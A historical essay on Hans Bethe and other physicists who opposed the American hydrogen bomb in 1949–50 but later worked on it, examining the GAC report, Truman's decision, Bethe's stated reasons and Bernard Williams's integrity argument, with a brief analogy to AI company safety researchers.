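# Physicists who joined the hydrogen bomb effort while opposing it

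## What did the United States decide about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950?

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing hydrogen isotopes and needs a fission (atomic) bomb to set it off. President Harry Truman committed the United States to pursuing it in January 1950, and American scientists exploded the first large device in November 1952. Several physicists who worked on it had argued, months before they started, that the country should not build it. The best known is Hans Bethe, a German-born theorist at Cornell University, who turned the work down in October 1949 and later took it up. These physicists had to decide whether they could do more good inside the project or outside it. Safety researchers at AI companies who fear what those companies are building face a similar choice.

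### The weapon and the people in charge of it

In a fission bomb, nuclei of uranium or plutonium split and release neutrons that split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb joins light nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and tritium, a still heavier isotope that has to be made in reactors. Kenneth Ford, who joined the project as a graduate student in 1950, explains in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) that a chain reaction needs no great heat and can run through a lump of material almost all at once, while fusion needs enormous heat and spreads from place to place, as a fire does. The designers therefore planned to start the fusion with a fission bomb. Physicists called the weapon the Super. The design they had in mind in 1949, now known as the classical Super, later proved impractical.

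The Super's fuel was cheap, and adding more of it made a bigger explosion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists that advised the government on atomic energy, saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it. The committee expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the existing atomic bombs. The area a bomb devastates grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy would devastate about a hundred times the area, or hundreds of square miles. Because that is larger than any airfield or arms factory but about the size of a great city and its suburbs, many physicists concluded that the Super was a weapon against whole populations. A smaller version would have avoided this objection, but the committee saw no chance that it would be an economical alternative to ordinary atomic bombs.

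The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body of five commissioners, had run the American nuclear programme since 1947. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer and former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its weapons laboratory was Los Alamos, in New Mexico, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs during the war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, chaired the nine-member General Advisory Committee (GAC). Los Alamos also relied on consultants, who held security clearances and worked there for weeks or months at a time while keeping their university posts.

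Los Alamos had studied the Super during the war, at low priority, and kept a small effort going afterwards. The historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, warn against dividing the physicists into two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and the Italian-born physicist Enrico Fermi endorsed the weapon during the war, opposed it in September 1945, and as members of the GAC supported slow research on it from 1947. Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born theorist who had pressed for the Super since 1942, recalled that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949: one for eight months, one for a month, and Teller himself for about two months.

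### The Soviet test and the campaign for a crash programme

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up debris from the test over the North Pacific, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The physicist Herbert York, who later directed a rival weapons laboratory at Livermore, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Most atomic scientists had predicted an interval of four or five years, but officials and members of Congress reacted as though nobody had warned them.

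Teller and a few allies saw the Super as the answer. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, asked for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, made the case to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They told him that the Soviets might already be ahead and that they feared, for the first time, that America could lose a war. Teller sent the director of Los Alamos a list of about 28 people to recruit, with Fermi at the top, and travelled to Cornell to try to win over Bethe. Teller wrote in an open letter to colleagues that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless."

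### The General Advisory Committee's report

The AEC asked its advisers whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and whether one was worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October; the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from diplomats, generals and Bethe, who described the technical obstacles. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's chief value would be psychological.

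Lilienthal's diary, which Galison and Bernstein quote, records that on Saturday, 29 October, James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, flatly opposed the weapon on moral grounds. Fermi thought that the country had to explore it, and that doing so left open whether to use it. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, expected the government to go ahead whatever the committee wrote, and thought the only question was who would be willing to join in. But by Sunday, both Fermi and Rabi had signed a statement opposing the weapon.

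The report has a common part, which all eight accepted, and two annexes. In the common part, the committee asked for more atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, a new reactor project, and studies of how to produce more fissionable material. It also backed the "booster", a fission bomb that a little fusion fuel makes more efficient. York stresses these passages because people have often taken Oppenheimer and the others for opponents of nuclear weapons in general, when they objected to one application of fusion.

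The eight wrote that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the Super had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They added that only a full test, not smaller experiments or further theoretical studies, could show whether a given model worked. All eight hoped that the world could avoid the weapon and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make.

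Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed it with him. The AEC had asked only about an all-out effort. The six recommended strongly against one and added, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Their main reason was that the danger to mankind outweighed any military gain. They argued that using the bomb would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide because its power had no limit. They feared the global effects of radioactivity from even a few very large explosions, and they expected world opinion to turn against a country that owned such a weapon. They acknowledged that the Soviets might build one anyway, but replied that an American programme would not deter them and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would serve for reprisal about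 as well as a Super. Finally, they saw a chance to set an example of limits on total war by renouncing the bomb.

The same annex contains a softer sentence, to the effect that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon until the climate of world opinion changed. At the 1954 hearings on his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. But when asked whether the annex opposed only a crash programme, he conceded, "No. It opposed the program," in an exchange reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

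In their minority annex, Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language than the majority and proposed a more flexible policy. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wrote that it went far beyond any military objective and that its use could not be justified on any ethical ground that respects the individuality and dignity of a human being, even an enemy. A war won with it, they wrote, would leave enmities for generations and large areas unfit to live in. They wanted the President to tell the world that starting to develop such a weapon was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors because the United States could probably detect a test and would still have atomic bombs for retaliation.

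Fermi and Rabi did not specify in their annex what should happen if Moscow refused. In the common part of the report, the committee said that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein infer that Fermi and Rabi thought America would need the weapon if the Soviets developed it. They also fault both groups for not explaining their disagreement or why they had supported slow research until that September.

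### Truman's decision

The AEC was also divided. In a memorandum that Lilienthal forwarded to Truman, three commissioners (Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth) recommended against developing the bomb "at this time" (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to develop the bomb with the military's agreement. All five accepted that an all-out programme would need scientists' support, and doubted that scientists would give it unless scientific leaders understood and backed the policy.

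Supporters of the bomb argued mainly from the Soviet threat. The Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. McMahon argued that there was no moral difference between one Super scorching 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs doing the same. Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose view would be decisive. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but was unconvinced. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by setting an example. In late January Smyth and Pike began to waver.

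On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. That day Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the work had already begun.

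Truman's letter to Lilienthal was narrower. According to the summary in the archive entry *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), it directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the AEC and the Department of Defense to set the scale and pace of the work together. Acheson had wanted his joint report with Johnson and Lilienthal to recommend putting off any decision on production, but gave way when Johnson objected. The report did raise the possibility that a feasibility programme might prejudge the larger decisions. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review Truman ordered on the same day as the letter, quotes that passage.

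In a Gallup poll taken between 28 January and 2 February, partly before and partly after the announcement, 73 percent of respondents supported developing the bomb and 18 percent opposed it. About half of all respondents preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

### Secrecy, Fuchs and the order of 10 March

Nearly all of this argument took place in secret. After a senator mentioned the Super on television and the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November 1949, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. His letter of 31 January 1950 renewed the ban, forbidding the release of further official information without his approval. Lilienthal brought the news to the GAC that afternoon. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party", especially once the members heard about the ban. Some asked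 whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay.

In March the AEC forbade its employees and consultants to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of thermonuclear weapons. Bethe had written an article on the bomb for the April issue of *Scientific American*. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports that about 3,000 copies of the issue were destroyed, although its editor maintained that the offending statements included information already in print. Robert Bacher, a physicist and former AEC commissioner, complained to Oppenheimer that speculation and misinformation were making sensible discussion impossible.

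British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on 2 February, two days after Truman's announcement. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had attended its conference on the Super in April 1946, and had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein explain Truman's decision without the case, though popular accounts sometimes list it among the causes. The arrest added to the alarm in the following weeks, since the Soviets might have whatever Fuchs had learned about the Super. Bethe argued in a secret 1952 history of the programme that this information would not by itself have enabled them to build it.

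Later in February the Joint Chiefs asked for all-out development. Truman sent the request back to his special committee, and on 10 March he approved its advice. His secret order gave the hydrogen bomb the highest urgency and required the AEC to prepare for production without waiting for proof that the weapon would work. In May the AEC decided to build two reactors at a new site, later Savannah River in South Carolina, to make tritium. The Korean War began on 25 June.

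The programme still lacked people. Ford recalls that very few physicists wanted to return to war work, and counts only three senior ones who came full time: Teller, John Wheeler of Princeton and Lothar Nordheim of Duke. John von Neumann, Fermi and Bethe made up some of the shortage as consultants. Von Neumann had wanted the bomb from the start, but Fermi had signed the minority annex and Bethe had turned down Teller's request to join the work.

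## How did Hans Bethe go from refusing the work to doing it?

Bethe turned Teller down in October 1949, campaigned publicly against the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 and, by his own account, started working on it that summer. His refusal was a change of mind, because he had helped study the weapon during the war without objecting.

### Wartime work and a patent

Bethe's work on fusion gave Teller good reason to want him. In the late 1930s Bethe had worked out the fusion reactions that power the stars, and in the summer of 1942 he joined Oppenheimer, Teller and others at Berkeley for early studies of a fusion weapon. Galison and Bernstein quote him recalling that the physicists expected the fission bomb to be simple, so that "we could concentrate our main effort on the problem of thermonuclear weapons." According to Teller's first rough equations, such a bomb might ignite the light elements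 in the earth's crust. Better calculations that summer removed the fear, though Bethe was still explaining to the public in 1950 why it was groundless.

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, Bethe became head of its Theoretical Division, which made him Teller's superior. The fission bomb turned out to be hard, and the laboratory soon treated the Super as a long-range project. Bethe described the friction that followed in a 1954 essay, which York reprinted as *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989). Teller declined to lead the detailed calculations for the plutonium bomb, and the division, already short of people, brought in British physicists, including Klaus Fuchs. Bethe eventually released Teller from atomic bomb work at Teller's request, and Teller spent nearly all of the war's last year on the Super. Galison and Bernstein find no sign that Bethe, or any other scientist at the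 laboratory, expressed moral doubts about the Super in those years.

After the war Bethe returned to Cornell, but an earlier printing of the same essay, *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, lists him as a consultant to Los Alamos from 1946 on. In it he recalls that the Soviet rejection of international control made many wartime colleagues willing to go back to weapons work, at least part-time. His refusal in 1949 therefore applied only to the Super, and he remained a consultant to the laboratory that was trying to build it. He had also stayed away from the April 1946 conference on the Super, although the physicist Philip Morrison had urged him to attend because he feared the enthusiasts would face too little criticism.

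Galison and Bernstein add that Bethe "even took out a patent on the device in 1949." They give no details, and the patent is probably less damning than it looks. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that the American government tried during the war to secure a patent monopoly over all of atomic energy, and kept many of the resulting patents secret. If Bethe's patent was part of that effort, it may have recorded old ideas for the government's benefit, and need not mean that he was pressing for the bomb in 1949.

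### Teller's invitation

For a few weeks after the Soviet test, Teller seemed to have won Bethe over. In October Teller told Luis Alvarez that they could count on Bethe, and on 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that Bethe was seriously considering a full-time return to Los Alamos. Teller had visited Bethe in Ithaca to persuade him, and both men then went to see Oppenheimer in Princeton. Bethe testified in 1954 that he had hoped for advice but found Oppenheimer as undecided as he was. That fits the letter to Conant, in which Oppenheimer called it folly to oppose exploring the weapon but thought it dangerous to rely on it "as the way to save the country and the peace."

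Bethe heard firmer views from two friends, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf had a long talk about what a hydrogen bomb war would be like and agreed that even a victory would not leave the kind of world they wanted to preserve. He apparently had a similar talk with Placzek. The three were so absorbed that Weisskopf and Placzek went home in each other's coats and Bethe missed his plane from New York. He then told Teller that he would not come.

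On Monday 31 October Bethe wrote to thank Weisskopf for their discussion "last week-end" and said he had passed on its spirit to several members of the AEC. He had been in Washington on Friday the 28th to brief the General Advisory Committee on the technical obstacles, so the discussion probably took place on 22 and 23 October. If so, he had turned against the weapon a week before the committee reported. This counts against the claim some supporters of the bomb later made to the FBI that Oppenheimer had talked leading scientists out of the work. Weisskopf and Placzek had done most of the persuading in Bethe's case.

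### Letters, a broadcast and an article

While Truman was deciding, Bethe did not want a public debate because he feared it would push the Soviets into a race. After the announcement of 31 January, he became one of the most visible opponents. In early February he, Weisskopf and ten other prominent physicists issued a statement at the end of the American Physical Society's meeting in New York. They called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and its use a betrayal of all standards of morality. But they asked only that the United States pledge not to use the weapon first, which it could do while building it.

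On 12 February Bethe appeared with Einstein, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme. He argued that armies could still aim atomic bombs at military targets, while the hydrogen bomb could only mean the wholesale destruction of civilians. He said Americans disliked the Soviet system for its methods, and asked whether they should defend their own values "by obliterating all Russian cities and their populations". He accepted one reason for developing the weapon: the Soviets might perfect it first and force the United States to surrender. He later gave a version of this reason when he explained why he had changed his mind.

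Two days later Bethe wrote at least three letters. He told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and that he would "completely refrain from any discussions related to the super-bomb," though he might change his decision if war broke out. He wrote to Gordon Dean of the AEC, who became its chairman that summer, that "I can not in good conscience work on this weapon" (Wellerstein 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*), and that the President's announcement had not changed his feelings. In the third letter, to Weisskopf, he discussed tactics. Oppenheimer had stressed to him the need to keep the issue alive, and Bethe planned articles for *Scientific American* and the *Atlantic Monthly*.

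Bethe published two articles in April. The one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, now republished as *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, begins with the physics of a hypothetical bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Bethe wrote that it would cause severe blast damage up to ten miles away, compared with one mile at Hiroshima, and that burns from the flash would kill people at twenty miles or more. He thought finding a practical way to detonate such a bomb would take much research and time.

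Bethe's moral argument in the article was that the conflict with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. He had little quarrel with the professed Soviet aim of a decent living for everyone, but he objected to the labour camps, the informers, the forced movement of populations and the broken treaties. He concluded that "if we wish to fight against them, our methods must be clean." He argued that a country that won by mass slaughter would invalidate its own cause, and that people would forget its ideals and remember its methods, which he compared to the warfare of Genghis Khan. Bethe agreed with the bomb's supporters that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but he expected a war fought with hydrogen bombs to destroy liberty as well, and an unforeseeably long time to pass before anyone could recover it.

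When the AEC intervened against the *Scientific American* article, its officials objected to technical passages. The moral argument was not what troubled them.

The campaign worried the people trying to staff the project. On 27 March Bradbury complained to an AEC official that Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf "and others whom they influence" lacked enthusiasm. According to an FBI memorandum of 10 March, Lewis Strauss, the AEC commissioner who had pushed hardest for the bomb, planned to show Bethe the parts of Fuchs's confession that dealt with the hydrogen bomb. He expected this to "straighten Bethe out" and to have a good effect on other physicists. Strauss might have thought the case would strongly affect Bethe because Fuchs had worked in his division. Galison and Bernstein, who asked Bethe about it in the 1980s, concluded that the case did not change his position.

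Around 1 April Bethe visited Los Alamos and defended the General Advisory Committee's report. He met what he called "almost universal hostility" from a staff that was enthusiastic about the bomb and working at high speed. The promise he had made to Bradbury six weeks earlier was hard to keep, because a consultant who went to Los Alamos in 1950 could hardly avoid the subject.

### From Korea to Los Alamos

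Bethe had told Bradbury that a war might change his mind, and the Korean War broke out in June 1950. In his 1954 essay, he wrote that he began to take part in the thermonuclear work that summer, hoping to prove that nobody could make such a weapon.

Galison and Bernstein are less consistent about the date. In one passage they write that the Korean fighting, including China's entry that autumn, led Bethe and other holdouts to agree reluctantly to consult. In another they write that he began consulting around the time the Teller–Ulam design became known, in the spring of 1951. After describing the June 1951 Princeton meeting, where the project's leaders reviewed that design, they write that "at last, Bethe joined the effort."

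Bethe probably started early, but on a small scale. He recalled attending a meeting at Los Alamos as a guest in October 1950, where he heard the General Advisory Committee's opinion of a coming fusion test, although in February he had sworn off all discussion of the subject. He cannot have done very much that summer. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he remembered an FBI agent questioning him about the Rosenberg spy case in Seattle, where he was teaching summer school for, he thought, the month of July. His attendance at the October meeting as a guest also suggests that he was on the edge of the project.

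Bethe had some reason to prefer the earlier date when he wrote his essay. In 1954 the AEC had just stripped Oppenheimer of his clearance, partly for opposing the bomb, and a physicist who had come forward soon after the invasion of Korea would look better than one who had waited a year. Yet he also admitted in the essay that he had hoped the project would fail, which was risky to write in 1954. Most likely, he consulted occasionally from the second half of 1950 and committed himself only after the breakthrough of 1951. The two dates matter because the project changed between them. In 1950 it had poor prospects. Bethe told the Oppenheimer hearing, in the exchange reprinted as *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that there was "really no clear technical program" when Truman gave his order, and that new calculations then showed that the optimism of 1949 was very shaky. By June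 1951 the laboratory had a design that he expected to work.

In the autumn of 1951 Teller complained to Oppenheimer about the leadership of the project at Los Alamos. He wanted Fermi, Bethe or Oppenheimer to replace Marshall Holloway, the experimental physicist in charge. Neither Fermi nor Bethe was available, and Bradbury showed no interest in bringing back Oppenheimer, his predecessor. Teller himself spent only two weeks at the laboratory between mid-October 1951 and mid-April 1952.

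Bethe moved to Los Alamos during that absence. In a letter to Dean dated 9 September 1952, which Wellerstein reproduces, he refers to his concerns "ever since I came here last February." Two years before the move, he had told Dean that he could not in good conscience do the work. In the September letter, he wanted to postpone the first full test, planned for 1 November, for political reasons.

### How much he contributed

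Wellerstein writes that Bethe "played a key role in the development of the Super bomb," and the museum's introduction to the 1993 interview describes him as playing an important role alongside Teller. Some accounts describe him as leading the theoretical effort during Teller's absence. But Bethe told his interviewer, the writer Richard Rhodes, "I did very little."

Bethe joked that his main contribution was to point out in a meeting that an inch is 2.54 centimetres. The engineers had been using 2.5, and their drawings never agreed. He said he had also overseen one difficult set of calculations and done some of his own on a related question. The main thing he remembered doing was answering an objection from Teller, who after leaving Los Alamos kept finding reasons why the device would fail. Teller argued that a certain instability would ruin it. Bethe knew the subject well, worked through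 the problem, concluded that the instability would not arise and sent Teller the analysis. He guessed that he had worked at least as much on other matters during his stay, and said that his hydrogen bomb work "was not critical to success."

The chronology supports Bethe on the central point. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, had found the new approach by March 1951, and Teller had sketched out a new type of bomb in early April. Bethe had no part in the invention. He also did not formally run the theoretical work, since the physicist Carson Mark headed the Theoretical Division throughout. About twenty months passed between the invention and the test, and Bethe was at Los Alamos for seven or eight of them.

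Bethe may still have understated his part in the work. He was not modest about everything in that interview. He told Rhodes he was very proud of a component of the first atomic bomb that he thought he had invented with a colleague, and for which he had received no credit. But he said of the hydrogen bomb that he "would have loved it if it had never been done," which gave him a motive to think his own work on it made little difference. Teller's history of the project, published in *Science* in 1955, credited 51 scientists and praised Bethe's contribution. But Teller was then trying to make peace with colleagues who had shunned him for testifying against Oppenheimer, so he also had a motive for his praise.

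The work Bethe described also mattered more at Los Alamos than he acknowledged. The laboratory had spent much of 1950 discovering that the 1946 calculations on which Teller had based his campaign for the Super were wrong. Bethe himself complained in 1954 that Teller had led the whole country into "an adventurous program" on calculations that Teller must have known were very incomplete. After those errors, a senior theorist who could tell a real flaw from an imaginary one was valuable, especially when the objections came from the inventor of the design. Bethe probably made the first test a little more certain, and perhaps a little earlier, but the laboratory had other good theorists and would very likely have succeeded without him.

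Bethe's decision to join may also have encouraged other physicists to do so. Bradbury and Strauss both believed that others followed his lead, and from 1952 no one could cite his refusal as a reason to stay away. Galison and Bernstein, however, name nobody who joined because he did.

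## What reasons did Bethe give, and do they hold together?

Between 1954 and 1993 Bethe explained his change of mind many times, to a security board, journalists and historians. He gave five reasons in all. He hoped to prove that nobody, American or Soviet, could make the bomb. The country was at war in Korea. He believed that once a race had begun, the United States had to try to win it. He also argued that somebody else would do the work if he refused, and that he might be a force for disarmament if he stayed around Los Alamos. Obituarists and reviewers mostly quote the last two reasons, but Bethe mentioned neither in his two accounts from 1954.

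### His accounts in order of date

At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance, one of Oppenheimer's lawyers asked Bethe whether he would have felt differently about the work in 1949 if the Teller–Ulam design had already existed. Bethe thought he might have. He said "the main motive" for starting work in the summer of 1950 had been the hope of proving thermonuclear weapons impossible, which he believed would have made the country safer than anything else could. Once the new design made the bomb look possible, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible." The answer helped Oppenheimer because it showed that a loyal physicist's attitude could depend on whether a good design existed. It also made Bethe's own refusal, which he had based mainly on moral grounds, sound more technical than it had been.

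Bethe wrote his essay the same year to answer a book by the journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair, which gave Los Alamos no credit for the bomb. In it he still called the bomb a calamity, and he offered the same two reasons at more length. Until the spring of 1951 he kept hoping for a proof that the bomb was impossible, which would have applied to the Soviets as well as the Americans. After that he cooperated because he thought a country "engaged in a race" must try to win it, although "one can try to forestall the race itself."

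The other reasons come from a profile by the journalist Lee Edson in the *New York Times Magazine* of 10 March 1968. *In Memoriam*, Garwin and von Hippel's (2005) obituary of Bethe, reprints the passage. Bethe said that if he had not worked on the bomb "somebody else would," and that around Los Alamos "I might still be a force for disarmament." He added that this had seemed quite logical, "but sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist." By 1968 he had advised a president and campaigned for a test ban, and that same month he and Richard Garwin published an article against missile defences. After doing that work, he could easily have remembered disarmament as a reason for joining even if it had not been one at the time.

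Bethe gave Charles Weiner a fuller account in 1972, in the American Institute of Physics' *Hans Bethe*. He said he had gone to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 meaning to work only on fission weapons. While he was there, Ulam and an assistant were getting results that suggested the Super would fail, which gave him new hope. The Korean War had just broken out, and he was afraid the Soviets would attack in Europe as well. That autumn at Cornell, he had George Bell, one of his best graduate students, work with him on showing in more detail why the bomb would not work. He changed his mind as soon as he learned of the new design. His 1954 accounts imply instead that he went to Los Alamos to disprove the bomb. The later version is more detailed and makes him look less purposeful, so it is probably closer to what happened.

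The historian Martin Sherwin interviewed Bethe, mostly about Truman's choice, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*. By then Bethe thought Truman had been obliged to develop the bomb, because no agreement with Stalin was possible and Americans could not know what the Soviets were doing. But he believed Truman could have stopped short of testing it. In 1954, Bethe had still thought an agreement with Moscow was worth trying.

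In a 1993 interview with Richard Rhodes, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bethe gave the Teller–Ulam design as the main reason he changed his mind. Either country could now build the bomb, and he thought it better for the United States to do so first. He agreed that the Korean War had also influenced him, but he did not mention his hope of proving the bomb impossible. The two "main" reasons are compatible, since in 1954 he was explaining why he started work on the bomb and in 1993 why he committed himself to it.

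| Account | Prove it impossible | Country at war | Win the race | Somebody else would | Force for disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony, 1954 | yes | | yes | | |
| Essay, 1954 | yes | | yes | | |
| Edson, 1968 (the passage above) | | | | yes | yes |
| Weiner, 1972 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Sherwin, 1982 | | | as a defence of Truman | | |
| Rhodes, 1993 | | yes | yes | | |

The eighteen-year gap before Bethe spoke of disarmament does not prove that he made up the motive afterwards. In 1954 it would have been unwise to tell the AEC that he had joined a weapons project to further disarmament, though he did tell the security board that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which was hardly safer. His conduct is better evidence. According to the 1972 interview, he was at Los Alamos in January 1951 arguing against the bomb, and in September 1952 he asked Dean to postpone the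 test. He tried to restrain the project from inside, whether or not he had joined it for that purpose.

### Proving the bomb impossible and winning the race

Bethe gave two reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hans A. Bethe* quotes him as wishing at first to "clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work," and later fearing that "the Russians could and would do it, too." His defence was that he held these reasons at different times. They would conflict if he held them together, because a physicist trying to prove the bomb impossible hopes the calculations will show that it fails, while one racing to build it hopes they will show that it works.

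In his 1954 essay, Bethe ranked the possible outcomes in a way that makes his two aims consistent. He thought it best if neither country had the bomb and worst if only the Soviets had it, with the situation of 1954, in which the Americans were ahead, in between. Someone with those preferences can reasonably look for proof that the bomb is impossible, and help build it once such a proof no longer seems likely to be found.

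Bethe's feelings did not change as neatly. He told Weiner that even in 1952 he was happy when something suggested that the device might fail. But he does not seem to have let this affect his work. When Teller argued that an instability would ruin the device, Bethe had reason to hope he was right, but showed that he was wrong.

The race argument is weaker than it looks, and Bethe supplied much of the evidence against it. He wrote in the essay that if only the Soviets had built the bomb, "our present situation would not be untenable." In 1982 he agreed with Sherwin that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would not have changed the military balance, given the American stock of atomic bombs. He thought the danger was that Truman would have looked very bad in public. That would have done a president real harm, but much less than the surrender Bethe had mentioned on television in February 1950.

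It was also unclear how soon the Soviets would find the design. Bethe wrote that it had surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939, and that nobody, including Teller, could have foreseen it. In the second half of *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*, he recalled telling a congressional committee in 1953 or 1954 that he could not predict when the Soviets would have a true hydrogen bomb, because that depended on someone having an idea, which might happen the next day or in twenty years. Yet in 1951 he had reasoned that because the design was almost sure to work, the Soviets could find it too. A design that is almost sure to work can still be hard to think of. This leaves a more cautious argument, that nobody could rule out a Soviet discovery and that the United States should not gamble against one.

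By testing first, the Americans may even have helped the Soviets catch up. Bethe told Sherwin about a British weapons scientist who said that Britain got the idea for its bomb from the radioactive debris of the Soviet test of 1955, and had the bomb three years later. The scientist suspected that the Soviets had learned the same way from the American test of 1952, also three years before their own. Bethe found this plausible because the dates fitted, but he did not claim to know. By 1993 he had read the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet bomb designer, and was surer than ever that the Soviets would have built the weapon whatever the Americans did. If the British scientist was right, though, the physicists who hurried to test first also sped up the Soviet bomb, and Bethe's request to postpone the test did more for the outcome he wanted than his work on the device did.

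### Duty in wartime

Bethe cannot have invented the Korean War as a reason in hindsight, because he told Bradbury four months before the invasion that a war might change his mind. It is odd, then, that he didn't give this reason in 1954, when it would have sounded patriotic.

The Korean War gave Bethe a good reason to help Los Alamos, but not obviously with the hydrogen bomb. He told Weiner that the war had made him more willing to do weapons work in general. An army in the field might have used improved fission weapons, which the General Advisory Committee had wanted all along, but nobody expected a hydrogen bomb in time for the fighting of 1950. In an April 1950 *Scientific American* article, which Garwin and von Hippel quote, Bethe had argued that a hydrogen bomb war would destroy liberty along with lives, and the outbreak of war made that objection more pressing.

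### Would somebody else have done it?

The replaceability argument is that refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. This was partly true in Bethe's case. He testified that adding people could not have sped up the laboratory's work between January 1950 and early 1951, since it had no sound idea for them to work on. According to the essay, the Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. By 1952, he told Weiner, the work was in good hands. But hardly any senior physicists wanted to come, and few people anywhere could have checked Teller's objections as Bethe did.

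The argument that someone else would have done the work also conflicts with the one about the race. If another physicist would have done it equally well, Bethe did not help the United States win by joining. At most, he could consistently claim that he made a small difference, but then he also helped slightly to bring about the bomb he called a calamity.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams built an example around this kind of reasoning in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has a doctorate in chemistry but no job, and he has small children and poor health. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George declines, the post will probably go to a rival without such scruples,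 who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges an action by its total consequences, seems bound to tell George to accept, because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

Williams thought that this was the wrong answer for George, and that utilitarians reach it too easily. They hold George as responsible for what the rival would do as for what he does himself, and treat his opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add to the total. Williams replied that such opposition may be one of the commitments a person has built his life around. He argued that telling George to drop it whenever other people's plans change the total attacks his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

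Bethe shared George's convictions but not his circumstances. He had a chair at Cornell, and when Strauss offered in 1949 to make up any loss of salary, Bethe could not make him understand that money was not the issue. More importantly, George does some good in the laboratory because he will work less eagerly than the rival, whereas Bethe wrote that he cooperated "to the best of my ability" once there was a sound programme. After the spring of 1951, he tried to delay the test by writing to Dean but did not hold back in his technical work, so he could not justify taking the job as George could.

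In 1983 someone asked Bethe whether a scientist may take part in immoral research because others will do it anyway. Briggle's encyclopedia entry, *Bethe, Hans*, quotes his reply. He said no, "but that is just to save my own soul," and added, "My refusal does not save the world." Critics of Williams make much the same complaint, that someone who refuses for the sake of integrity protects his own conscience and leaves other people to bear the consequences. Williams answered it in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. He argued that the charge is fair against a man who refuses so that he can think well of himself, but not against one who refuses because he cares about what the weapons would do. By this test Bethe was too hard on himself, because when he refused in 1949 and 1950 he hardly mentioned his soul and wrote and spoke about burned cities and lost liberties.

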